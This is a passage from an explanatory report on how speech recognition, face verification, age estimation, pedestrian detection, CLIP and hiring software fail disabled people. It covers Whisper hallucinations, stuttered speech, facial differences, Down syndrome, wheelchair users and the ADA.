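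Hallucinated text tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked them by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments. The method misses any hallucination that was the same in both transcripts, so the true number was probably higher.

In one recording, the speaker said only "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" In another, Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller" to someone's retelling of a story about a father and a cat stuck in a tree. The researchers judged that 38 per cent of the hallucinated transcripts contained harmful material, such as violence, invented relationships or health conditions, or false claims to authority. Such text could count against a speaker, for example in an automated job interview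 that relied on the transcript.

Whisper hallucinated in 1.7 per cent of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of those from the control group. When the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8 and 1.1 per cent.

The researchers suspected that pauses explained why speech from people with aphasia produced more hallucinations. On average, 41 per cent of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15 per cent in the control group, and segments with more silence were more likely to produce hallucinations. But pauses do not seem to explain the whole gap. In a regression that controlled for silence, word count and demographic details, speakers with aphasia still had about 44 per cent higher odds of a hallucination, although this estimate was not statistically significant by the usual standard.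 Segments with more words also carried a higher risk, and people with aphasia said fewer words per segment, which partly offset the effect of their pauses.

In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the service, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance alone could not explain the drop, since the published counts imply that about 125 of the segments had hallucinations in both earlier runs. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and found no comparable hallucinations. But the segments were chosen because Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the other services fail on different segments.

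Later work has mostly tested downloadable versions of Whisper on recordings that contain no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 40.3 per cent of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports a rate of 86.8 per cent for large-v3 on its combined test recordings, and 72.6 per cent for a much smaller version. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of room noise, and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. Results can therefore vary greatly depending on which sounds are tested and whether a stray full stop counts.

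These figures are consistent with the improvement in December 2023, because a hosted service can filter out silence before the model receives the audio, whereas Zolkepli ran the models without some of their usual safeguards. Noise and music are also a harsher test than a pause in an interview, so the results are not hallucination rates for people with aphasia. They do show that developers who build products on the downloadable model still face the underlying weakness. Adjusting the model's settings helps only to a limited extent, according to *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025).

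Training the model on noise paired with an empty transcript can make it less likely to write words over noise, but can also teach it to ignore speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had trained it this way. It wrote words over only 16.7 per cent of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41.1 per cent of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8 per cent for large-v3. Zolkepli got a better balance by also training on spoken examples of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words over 2.4 per cent of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7 per cent of the spoken phrases. Anyone adapting this method for people with faint or breathy voices would need to test it on them, because a model trained to ignore noise is most likely to mistake their speech for it.

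### Two correct transcripts

For stuttered speech, WER depends on whether the reference transcript includes repeated words, and WER cannot determine whether it should. Suppose a person says "and I got I I got it". A verbatim transcript keeps all seven words, while an intended transcript keeps only the four-word message, "and I got it". A system that produces either version has a WER of zero against the matching reference. Against the other reference, the short version has a WER of 43 per cent and the full version has a WER of 75 per cent.

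Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki scored 11 models both ways on 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stutter. The table gives the word error rates of four of them, with each one's rank among the 11 in brackets.

| Model | Against intended transcript | Against verbatim transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.85% (1st) | 21.95% (2nd) |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.13% (2nd) | 25.01% (3rd) |
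| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.84% (3rd) | 28.30% (6th) |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.43% (5th) | 17.20% (1st) |

The models' design helps explain the difference. Canary and Whisper have decoders that use the words already produced to predict the next one, so they tend to turn a broken sentence into a fluent one. The CTC model, named after a training method called connectionist temporal classification, predicts text from the sound at each moment and depends little on what came before, so it is less likely to drop a repeated word. The NVIDIA models were trained largely on the same data, so differences in training data are less likely to explain the contrast between them.

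The pattern is not as neat across all 11 models. Two CTC models had nearly the same error against both references, and one weak model with a Whisper-style decoder did better on verbatim transcripts. Canary did well against both. The change in ranking matters most for the NVIDIA CTC model, which would look mediocre in an ordinary test but was the most accurate at recording what people actually said.

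Which transcript is better depends on what it is for. Someone dictating an email wants the message, while a speech-language pathologist, a clinician who assesses and treats speech disorders, needs to see where the person stuttered. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 pathologists in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*. The people who stutter generally rated intended transcripts as more useful, and the pathologists preferred verbatim ones.

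The Speech Accessibility Project's challenges avoid choosing between verbatim and tidied transcripts by comparing each utterance with both and keeping the lower error. This is fair to developers, who might reasonably have aimed at either. But a system can tidy one sentence and preserve the stutters in the next without penalty, so a speech pathologist or a person dictating cannot tell from the final score which system would suit them.

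### Personal models

Fine-tuning on many disabled speakers still leaves high error rates for those who sound least like the others. A developer can also tune the recogniser on recordings of the one person who will use it. Guo and colleagues credited the early successes with deaf speech to such personal models, and a 2021 study by Green and colleagues reported that they could outperform human listeners on short phrases of disordered speech. In *From Speaker-Independent to Speaker-Specific*, Jiang (2026) applies this approach to aphasia in two stages, tuning Whisper first on a range of speakers and then on an individual.

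Nguyen and colleagues did not build personal models, but their results suggest what training on a user's own recordings might add. They compared character error rates according to whether the speaker and the sentence had appeared in the fine-tuning data. The last column here is calculated from their figures.

| Speaker and sentence | Before fine-tuning | After | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
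| New speaker, new sentence | 9.89% | 6.42% | 35% |
| Known speaker, new sentence | 9.32% | 5.02% | 46% |
| New speaker, sentence known from other people | 16.18% | 2.58% | 84% |
| Known speaker, sentence known from the same person | 12.90% | 0.75% | 94% |

The model made somewhat fewer errors with speakers from its training data, and far fewer with sentences from its training data. These are only associations, because the groups contain different people and different kinds of sentence. The benefit of a familiar voice is probably overstated, since the known speakers' test recordings came from the same sessions as their training recordings. Still, the results suggest that personal recordings would help most with a fixed set of phrases. Someone who wants to control the lights and phone a relative could record those commands and expect good results, but free conversation would improve less.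 Among the 30 known speakers with the highest error rates, the model got 5.84 per cent of characters wrong in sentences they had recorded before and 29.03 per cent in new ones, although the researchers warn that their way of choosing these speakers exaggerates the contrast.

The same result means that a developer who tests a recogniser on prompts that also appeared in training could report an error rate well under half the rate users will get when they say something new.

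A personal model brings the extra work that Guo and colleagues warned about. The user has to record enough speech, and someone has to make sure the transcripts are right. The volunteers whose speech Nguyen and colleagues trained on recorded about 50 minutes each on average, though a personal model might need more or less. Speaking for that long may exhaust a person with severe dysarthria, and someone with ALS may have to repeat the process as the disease changes their voice. Every user also has to trust a company with recordings that may reveal a medical condition.

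*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested an easier approach, which is to describe the speaker's condition to a multimodal language model that accepts both audio and text. Correct clinical details gave at best a small advantage over wrong ones.

### Assistants that stop listening

A voice assistant must detect when a person has finished speaking, which transcription tests usually don't measure. Many assistants treat a silence as the end of a request, so they stop recording when someone who stutters falls silent during a block. Even a perfect recogniser cannot transcribe the rest of the sentence, because the device never recorded it.

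This complaint recurred in the survey by Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, where one respondent wished to change "the fact that they stop listening when you start stuttering". About 42 per cent of the 40 people who stutter said they did not use voice-based AI tools. Those who did often described mainstream assistants such as Siri as "not at all accessible" or "not very accessible". Respondents linked the failures to frustration and anxiety, and many avoided the technology as a result.

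The survey collected self-reported answers from 40 people, so the figure of 42 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points. Clinicians distributed it through their professional networks, and most respondents were under 45 and rated their stutter as mild to moderate. The survey therefore cannot show how often assistants interrupt people who stutter. It does show a problem with measuring accuracy only among current users, because the people an assistant serves worst may already have stopped using it.

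Most respondents also stuttered much more in some situations, particularly in formal conversations or under pressure. A recogniser that works on a relaxed recording made at home may therefore fail for the same person on an important phone call.

The live track of the 2026 challenge brings tests a little closer to everyday use. The entries from Nguyen and colleagues ran on ordinary processors, and their final text typically appeared about half a second after the recording ended, with a character error rate of about 8 per cent. But the Speech Accessibility Project measures that delay from the known end of each recording, so a system can score well on speed and accuracy without judging whether a silent speaker has finished or is still trying to say the next word.

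## Computer vision: identity checks, faces and people in the street

Software that checks identity by face must find and approve a face before comparing it with anything, so it can fail before the comparison begins. A voice assistant fails similarly early when it stops recording during a stuttering block, before it has tried to recognise a word. Other vision systems estimate a person's age, look for pedestrians or name the objects in a photograph, and each can fail differently with an unusual person or picture.

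### How a face check works

Someone who opens a bank account by phone usually photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie. The software looks for a face in the selfie, draws a box around it, and often marks landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. *FaceKit* (2026), which describes a toolkit for studying the faces of people with rare diseases, cautions that most landmark detectors were trained on typical faces. On a face with a very different structure, they may put the points where they would be on a typical face, and the error carries into every later measurement.

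The system then checks that the picture is sharp and well lit, that the whole face is in view and, usually, that both eyes are open. A tremor can blur the picture. A blind person may not know that half their face is outside the frame, especially if the app gives instructions only on the screen. Someone with a permanently swollen eyelid cannot follow an instruction to open both eyes.

Many systems also test for liveness, so that an impostor can't pass by holding up a photograph of somebody else. Some ask the user to blink, smile or turn their head. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, when Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to a bank branch in July 2023 to open an account, staff insisted that she blink for a "live photograph", which her injuries made impossible. She took the matter to India's Supreme Court, which ruled in April 2025 that the authorities must make such checks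 accessible (Simte, 2025, *Access Denied*).

If the selfie passes, a neural network converts the face into a faceprint, a list of numbers. During training, the network learns to give similar lists to two pictures of one person and dissimilar lists to pictures of different people. A common way to compare faceprints *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' overall size. Identical faceprints score 1, and those of unrelated people tend to score near 0. The system accepts the match if the score exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets according to how much security it wants.

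Verification compares a selfie with one document, while identification searches for a face among many stored ones. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) explains that identification needs a higher threshold to be equally secure. If each comparison has a probability *f* of wrongly matching two people, and the errors are independent, a search through *N* strangers produces at least one wrong match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. When *f* is 1 in 1,000 and the database holds 1,000 people, the probability is 63 per cent.

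### Failure to enrol, false rejection and false match

Face checks produce three main kinds of error. In a failure to enrol, the system cannot obtain a usable faceprint. In a false rejection, it scores two pictures of the same person below the threshold for a match. In a false match, it accepts two different people as the same person.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false rejections. It does not help people who cannot enrol, because they have no score to compare. The false rejection rate can also leave these people out. If 15 of a bank's 1,000 customers cannot enrol and the system wrongly rejects 10 of the other 985, the false rejection rate is about 1 per cent, but 2.5 per cent of all customers cannot get in.

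People notice immediately when a false rejection or a failure to enrol keeps them out of their own accounts, but when a false match lets somebody else in, the account holder may not find out until money is missing.

### What people with facial differences report

*Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* reports the results of a survey launched in late 2024 by the campaign group Face Equality International. The respondents were people whose faces look different because of conditions such as birthmarks, burns, paralysis or surgery. Among those who had tried automatic passport gates, 12 per cent said the gates never worked for them, 23 per cent said they worked occasionally, 23 per cent said sometimes and 27 per cent said always. For banking and similar secure apps, 14 per cent said the technology never worked, 4 per cent said occasionally, 29 per cent said sometimes and 21 per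 cent said every time.

The whole survey had 60 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points on some of these figures, and this sample was not random. The group recruited through its own social media channels and those of its members and activists, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply. The survey also had no comparison group, which matters because passport gates turn away many travellers with ordinary faces. Respondents often could not tell whether their face or something else had caused the problem.

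The individual accounts are more useful for locating failures. Two people described a failure to enrol. One could not set up face unlocking on a new phone because it kept prompting them to raise their chin, which they put down to their small, receding jaw. The other could not make transfers with their bank app because it could not register their face. Another person could not open an account because the app "would not approve that I was human", which sounds like a liveness check. Others enrolled successfully but had trouble later, when their face had changed during healing or they were not wearing their usual camouflage make-up.

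Some of these failures affected access to work and medical care. One respondent's job offer depended on a criminal record check, but two identity apps would not accept their face as real. Another could not register for online medical care because the software did not match them to their identity photograph, and nobody was available to help.

In the survey, people whose condition affects how their face moves seemed to have more trouble, which blink tests might explain, but Face Equality International says the data are too thin to confirm this. People who rated their facial difference as barely visible also reported problems.

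*Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome* (Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier mobile banking app trial that included a control group of non-disabled people. Participants with several kinds of disability all struggled to present their faces as enrolment required, and their error rates differed noticeably from the control group's.

For blind people, the main difficulty is taking the picture. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) used Reddit posts and interviews with 16 blind and low-vision people to study how they prove their identity to government services. It found that inaccessible selfie, liveness and document checks pushed people towards less secure channels. Even if these checks stop impostors elsewhere, they may therefore make blind people who cannot complete them easier to defraud. Interviews with 16 people cannot show how often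 this happens.

### Finding an unusual face

Controlled tests can separate the steps that a user experiences as one failure. In *Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection*, Gurkan and Suchow (2021) tested only whether software could find the face. They collected 1,000 high-resolution photographs of people with distinctive appearances, each showing a single face in a fairly straightforward pose.

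Ten people drew a box around each face, and the researchers took the median position of each side as the correct box. They scored the software by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

A face counted as found if the IoU was above 0.5. Amazon's commercial service found 95 per cent of the faces, Google's 58 per cent and Microsoft's 57 per cent. The best of the six freely available detectors found 91 per cent and the worst, a much older design, found 34 per cent. Individual human annotators scored 95 per cent.

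Google's result may be partly due to where its software draws the box around a face. Its average IoU was 0.55, barely above the cut-off. If a face measures 10 units by 10 and the software draws a box of 14 by 15 around it, the IoU is 100/210, or 0.48. The study would record a failure even though the software had detected the face.

Only 325 of the photographs show people with genetic disorders or injuries from severe accidents. The rest show members of particular cultural groups, followers of fashion trends and people with body modifications. The researchers reported one overall detection rate for each service and had no matched set of ordinary faces, so the results do not measure how much worse the services are for disabled people. Amazon's result does show that software can find most of the faces in the full set.

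A system can detect a face but misplace its landmarks, the points that mark features such as the eyes and mouth. Amazon's landmarks were off by an average of 15.9 per cent of the size of the face. On a face 200 pixels across, that is about 32 pixels, roughly the distance from an eye to its eyebrow. MTCNN, a free detector, had a lower average landmark error of 6.4 per cent, but it found only 77 per cent of the faces. These results are from 2021, and the makers can update their products at any time.

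### Down syndrome and false matches

Rathgeb and colleagues tested the comparison step with 1,058 pictures of 98 people with Down syndrome, taken from YouTube videos. They ran the pictures through two programs that assess image quality and five face recognisers, two of them commercial. As a baseline, they used a set of celebrity photographs and a set taken under more controlled conditions.

The quality programs gave people with Down syndrome much the same scores as other people photographed under similar conditions. But all five recognisers gave unusually high similarity scores to pairs of different people with Down syndrome. To keep false matches to 1 in 1,000, one recogniser, ArcFace, needed a threshold of 0.25 for celebrities and 0.52 for people with Down syndrome. One of the commercial systems needed thresholds of 0.30 and 0.80 respectively.

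If an operator kept ArcFace's threshold at 0.25, the system would accept roughly 31 per cent of pairs of different people with Down syndrome as the same person. This rough estimate uses the published average score for these pairs, 0.20, and the standard deviation, 0.10. It assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which fits the published thresholds well. At 0.29, the threshold derived from the more controlled photographs, the system would still accept about 18 per cent.

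Both people in every comparison had Down syndrome, so this does not mean that a third of strangers could unlock the phone of someone with the syndrome. The risk is greatest where several people with Down syndrome share a home or a day centre, or where police or a shop search a database that includes someone with the syndrome.

People with Down syndrome share some facial features, such as a flatter nose bridge and a small chin. A network trained on few pictures of them may treat those features as signs of one individual and fail to learn to tell people with the syndrome apart. The researchers recommend more training pictures, which should help here more than with most disabilities because the group has shared features that a network can learn.

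The study could not measure false rejection because each person's pictures came from a single video, which made them more alike than a selfie and a passport photograph taken years earlier. Pairs of pictures of the same person scored very highly, and the researchers do not expect more false rejections at ordinary thresholds. They would expect more if an operator raised the threshold to prevent false matches.

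### Guessing age and gender

Some services estimate characteristics from a face without identifying the person. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), Rondina, Vinci and colleagues tested two commercial tools, from Amazon and Clarifai, on 200 pictures of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it, with equal numbers of men and women. Both tools gave the right gender for 85 per cent of men with Down syndrome. For men without it, Amazon's tool was right for 94 per cent and Clarifai's for 97 per cent.

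Every male with Down syndrome whom the tools misgendered was a child or adolescent, so the gap may partly reflect the ages in the two sets. The tools gave the wrong gender with at least 99 per cent confidence for about 5 per cent of the pictures of males with Down syndrome.

Overall, the tools did not appear to be worse at estimating the age of people with Down syndrome. Amazon's tool chose the right age range for 52 per cent of people with Down syndrome and 45 per cent of the others, and Clarifai's did so for 48 and 49 per cent respectively. But the direction of the errors differed between the two groups. The researchers published the full counts, so readers can calculate how often each tool placed people in their twenties in a range below 20.

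| Tool | People with Down syndrome | People without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 15 of 51 (29%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Clarifai | 17 of 51 (33%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The numbers are small, and a range of 10 to 19 includes some adults. Clarifai's tool also put five adults with Down syndrome, two of them in their thirties, in the 3 to 9 range, but no adults in the control group. The control pictures mostly show famous people, who may look younger because of make-up or surgery, so a fairer comparison might find a wider gap. An age gate that relied on such a tool would lock out some disabled adults, and nobody could tell this from the tool's average accuracy.

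Governments and websites now use age estimation more widely. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports an average error of 0.75 years for children up to five and about four years for people over 45. The model tended to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of older people. These figures don't show how the error varies with disability.

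The review *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) mentions facial deformities among the characteristics that could affect accuracy. An undated opinion piece, *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, argues that nobody has measured the problem for disabled faces as rigorously as for other groups. Rondina and colleagues' experiment is a start, but it covers one syndrome and two tools that were not built to enforce an age limit.

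### What a pedestrian detector can miss

A pedestrian detector turns a camera image into a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a chosen level. Researchers usually count a pedestrian as found if a remaining box overlaps the correct one with an IoU of at least 0.5, the same test that Gurkan and Suchow used for faces. Everyone else is a miss:

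miss rate = pedestrians missed / all pedestrians present

The miss rate depends heavily on the detector and on the confidence score required to count a detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians photographed from vehicles in 31 European cities. Raising the required confidence from 0.25 to 0.75 increased one detector's miss rate from 34 to 61 per cent, and the most accurate detector's from 6 to 11 per cent.

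Mobility aids change the outline a detector has to recognise. A wheelchair user is shorter and wider than someone standing, and the chair may hide their legs. A person pushing the chair can merge with its occupant into one shape. A cane may be only a few pixels wide. Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues (2023) write in *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset to Improve Traffic Safety* that people with mobility impairments are harder to see in traffic partly because of their smaller silhouettes and unusual postures, and that common datasets contain very few of them.

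Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed people more often when they stood with their legs parallel or were seen from the side, as someone crossing the road would be. A hidden lower body raised the miss rate more than a hidden head. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, one detector's miss rate was about 32 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden, but only about 4 points higher when the left eye was. This suggests that detectors would miss wheelchair users more often, since their legs are often partly hidden. The evidence is indirect because the study compared postures and hidden joints, not disabilities.

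### Datasets of people with mobility aids

*X-World*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, compared how well a standard model detects wheelchair users and other pedestrians. The researchers took 383 images from the internet, mostly from YouTube videos, showing 1,494 pedestrians, 264 of whom used wheelchairs. They had the model trace each person's outline without training it on any mobility aids. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls if the model misses people, raises false alarms or draws outlines badly. The model scored 48.8 for pedestrians without wheelchairs and 22.5 for wheelchair users. A version trained on German street scenes scored 35.7 and 4.5.

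Other researchers have trained detectors on pictures of disabled pedestrians and tested them on more pictures of the same kind. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, used pictures taken in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal, where graduate students acted as users of wheelchairs, walkers and canes. The dataset has more than 28,000 images in nine categories. Sharma, Hade and Tian (2022), in *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, used 2,000 images from the internet and put everyone with a visible mobility aid into one category.

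The table shows average precision in each test. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tasks and images differ.

| Test | Trained on mobility aid users? | Ordinary pedestrians | Wheelchair users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, real images | No | 48.8 | 22.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated images | No | 30.2 | 8.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated images | Yes | 62.8 | 31.3 |
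| Liu and colleagues, YOLOX detector | Yes | 44.1 | 72.2 |
| Sharma and colleagues, YOLOX detector | Yes | 47.8 | 68.0 (any mobility aid) |

Only the tests without such training show how an existing model treats wheelchair users. The results from Liu and Sharma and their colleagues show that a detector can learn to recognise a wheelchair, which has a distinctive shape, but not that detectors already on the road have learned to, or that wheelchair users are safer than other pedestrians.

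The high scores in Montréal also come from an easy setting. Liu and colleagues recorded everything on one day, in one place, with three wheelchairs. In their simulator, Zhang and colleagues tested a model on wheelchairs and canes of designs it had not trained on. Its score for wheelchair users fell from 38.0 to 26.0, while its score for ordinary pedestrians hardly changed. A model may therefore still recognise someone in a custom-built chair poorly, even after a developer has added wheelchairs to the training data.

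In the simulator, training more than tripled the score for wheelchair users, but the gap between them and other pedestrians widened from 21 points to about 31.

Cane users had the lowest scores in Montréal, where the best of seven detectors reached an average precision of 14.0 for them. The detectors often found a cane user but labelled them an ordinary pedestrian, which counts as an error when the task includes naming the category. The low score therefore does not mean that the best detector missed most cane users. A car should brake for a pedestrian with or without a cane, but the label may still matter because a blind person exploring a kerb with a cane may take longer to cross than software predicts.

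Zhang and colleagues' untrained model scored 69.0 for pedestrians with visual impairments, well above its score for other pedestrians. The researchers attribute this to the pictures, which often showed a cane user alone and in the centre of the frame, so the higher score may not mean that cane users are easier to detect in general.

### From a missed box to a moving vehicle

The results above come from camera images alone, so they cannot be converted into a risk of collision. Many vehicles combine several cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and track objects over time. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it may detect them in the next, or another sensor may register them as an obstacle of unknown type.

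Extra sensors can't solve the problem alone, because the software must still determine how to respond to an object it has sensed. Sharma and colleagues attribute the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber car in 2018 to software that had classified her as a false alarm. Even perfect detection would not have helped Treviranus's friend, who travels backwards in her wheelchair, if the models had then predicted the wrong direction.

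A robot can endanger a wheelchair user without hitting them. Zhang and colleagues describe a delivery robot at the University of Pittsburgh that, in October 2019, waited to cross on a kerb ramp and blocked a doctoral student in a wheelchair from getting off the road. She reportedly had to wait in moving traffic, and the company paused its service. It is unclear from this account whether the robot failed to detect her or detected her and did not move. A test of deployed vehicles would need to record both whether the vehicle detects a person and how it responds, with real users of different mobility aids and all the vehicle's sensors running.

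### Photographs by blind people

Blind people also use computer vision, for example to find out which tin they have picked up. Guo and colleagues noted in 2019 that recognition systems often make more errors on photographs taken by blind people. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023), Massiceti, Longden and colleagues measured the difference for CLIP, an OpenAI model that many other vision systems build on.

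CLIP was trained on pictures paired with captions. It converts a picture into one list of numbers and a phrase into another, then compares the two lists by cosine similarity, much as a face recogniser compares two faceprints. To name an object, it compares the picture with every candidate label and picks the closest.

The researchers tested 25 variants of CLIP, trained on between 80 million and 3.8 billion image-text pairs. On average, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on pictures taken by blind and low-vision people than on pictures from the web. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best variant to 22.8 for the worst. The two groups of pictures differ in the objects they show as well as in who took them, so the 15-point gap does not isolate the effect of blur or bad framing.

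A second comparison used only videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. The models had to choose the object's name from 20 options. When the object was alone in view, they were right 58.9 per cent of the time for everyday things such as keys, 41.8 per cent for objects that assist blind people, and 36.5 per cent for things that only blind people use, such as guide canes. In cluttered scenes, these figures fell to 50.9, 25.8 and 22.6 per cent. Braille note-takers and devices that signal when a cup is nearly full were among the worst recognised.

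One reason may be that few captions mention these objects. In three large training collections, captions named everyday objects about 16 or 17 times as often as disability objects, after the researchers adjusted for the number of synonyms they searched for. Larger collections also seemed more repetitive. One had seven times as many phrases naming objects as another, but less than four times as many distinct phrases.

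More training data raised accuracy for both kinds of object but left the gap between them roughly constant. Giving the model five example pictures of an object sometimes narrowed the gap, though the user might have to take those pictures.

All 25 variants date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates should not be applied to the much more capable models that people now use to describe photographs. Larger versions of CLIP had a smaller overall accuracy gap on blind people's pictures, so newer models may cope better with poor framing and light. But larger versions did not close the gap for disability objects. A newer model that has still seen few pictures of a liquid level indicator could describe the rest of the kitchen correctly and get the indicator wrong.

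## Hiring and examinations: when difference is scored as lack of ability

A hiring score is harder to check than a transcript or a pedestrian detector's output, because employers rarely find out how well the people they rejected would have done the job. The most detailed accounts of how commercial hiring software treats disabled applicants come from legal complaints, several of them filed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). These complaints contain one side's allegations, many of which are disputed.

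### From behaviour to a score

HireVue, a US company, sells video interviews in which applicants record answers to set questions. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), its software can transcribe the answers, use a language model to interpret them, and pass the result to another model that scores the applicant on job skills. Other automated assessments similarly record something, extract features (measurements such as the length of an answer), compare them with those of people who have succeeded in the past, and apply a cut-off.

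A disability can affect what a test records. An applicant with a tremor may know which button to press in a game but press it late. A deaf applicant who cannot follow a spoken question may give a good answer to a different question.

Extracting features can add errors before scoring begins. If speech recognition loses half of what someone says, a thorough answer becomes short and vague.

The comparison depends on which people succeeded in the past. Among people who do not stutter, frequent hesitation may be a sign of poor preparation. A model trained on them could learn to deduct points for hesitation, and would then mark down a well-prepared applicant who stutters.

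The same bias in scoring reduces an applicant's chance of passing by a larger proportion when fewer applicants pass. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and an applicant loses half a standard deviation because of a disability. If half of all applicants pass, the deduction lowers this person's chance from 50 per cent to 31 per cent. If only 2 per cent pass, it lowers their chance from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

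### Validity

Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its user needs to know, so it depends on the purpose. Typing speed may be a good measure when hiring a live captioner but a poor one when hiring an architect. A strict time limit in an examination makes sense if speed is part of the skill, as it might be in emergency medicine. In a history exam, the same limit partly measures how fast a dyslexic student reads.

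A common way to gather evidence is to correlate test scores with later ratings of job performance. A correlation of 0 means that the scores do not predict the ratings at all, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. Such a study can overlook a test that fails completely for rare people. Suppose a game's scores have a correlation of 0.30 with performance, and that one player in 100 has a tremor that lowers their score by two standard deviations without affecting their work. The tremor adds variation that has nothing to do with performance, so the correlation across all players becomes

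0.30 / √(1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 2²) = 0.294

No ordinary validation study could detect that change. But if the employer set the cut-off so that half of the players without the tremor passed, only about 2 per cent of equally able players with it would.

Real studies may miss even more, because employers have performance ratings only for people they hired, so the calculation leaves out anyone the game screened out.

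### US law on tests that exclude disabled people

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), whose relevant section appears in ILRU's *Employment*, a page of US disability statutes, makes validity a legal question. Employers may not use a test or other requirement that excludes or tends to exclude a disabled individual or a class of disabled people, unless it is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Because the rule covers individuals, someone with a very rare condition can argue that a test screened them out, even though there may never be enough similar applicants for a statistical comparison.

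A separate rule limits medical questions and examinations. Before making a conditional job offer, an employer may ask whether an applicant can perform the tasks of the job, but may not ask about disability or require a medical examination. The ADA National Network's *Revisiting Disability-Related-Inquiries and Medical Examinations Under Title I of the ADA* explains that, before this rule, employers had been screening out people with invisible conditions such as epilepsy, heart disease and mental illness, whether or not they could do the work. A test can break this rule even if it rejects nobody, and it can break the screen-out rule without revealing anything about anyone's health.

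In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA in employment, published guidance on how both rules apply to software. The EEOC took it down in early 2025, after the change of administration, according to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that it was still missing in March 2026. A page titled "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" remained online, with broken links and a video. The guidance had never been binding, so removing it did not change the law.

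A change in enforcement may matter more to applicants. In September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close every investigation of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that people whose charges rested only on disparate impact received letters allowing them to sue for themselves. The agency also cut many jobs for statisticians and labour economists, who help to prove such cases. An applicant who suspects a hiring algorithm of discrimination may now have to investigate it without that help, and usually without access to the scores.

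State laws partly fill the gap, but they differ on whether a discriminatory effect is enough to break the law. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, cover automated hiring tools that have such an effect and can make vendors liable as well as employers. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires intent to discriminate. Few developers intend to misjudge people who are missing from their data, so the Texas law would rarely apply to this kind of error.

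### Video interviews

In 2023 a job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS over a video interview that allegedly scored qualities as broad as "reliability, honesty, and integrity", according to Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025). The case relied on a Massachusetts ban on lie detector tests and did not concern disability.

In March 2025, the ACLU filed a complaint about HireVue on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for Intuit, the company behind TurboTax. The ACLU alleges that she had good performance reviews and annual bonuses, and that her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion in 2024. Intuit required a HireVue interview. D.K. asked for a human captioner, but Intuit told her that the software had subtitles she could turn on. When she began, she found no such option and had to rely on her browser's error-prone automatic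 captions. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

The complaint combines two explanations, that D.K. could not reliably follow the questions and that software transcribed her deaf accent badly and then scored the transcript. The ACLU cites research in which speech recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, so the second explanation is plausible if such software was used.

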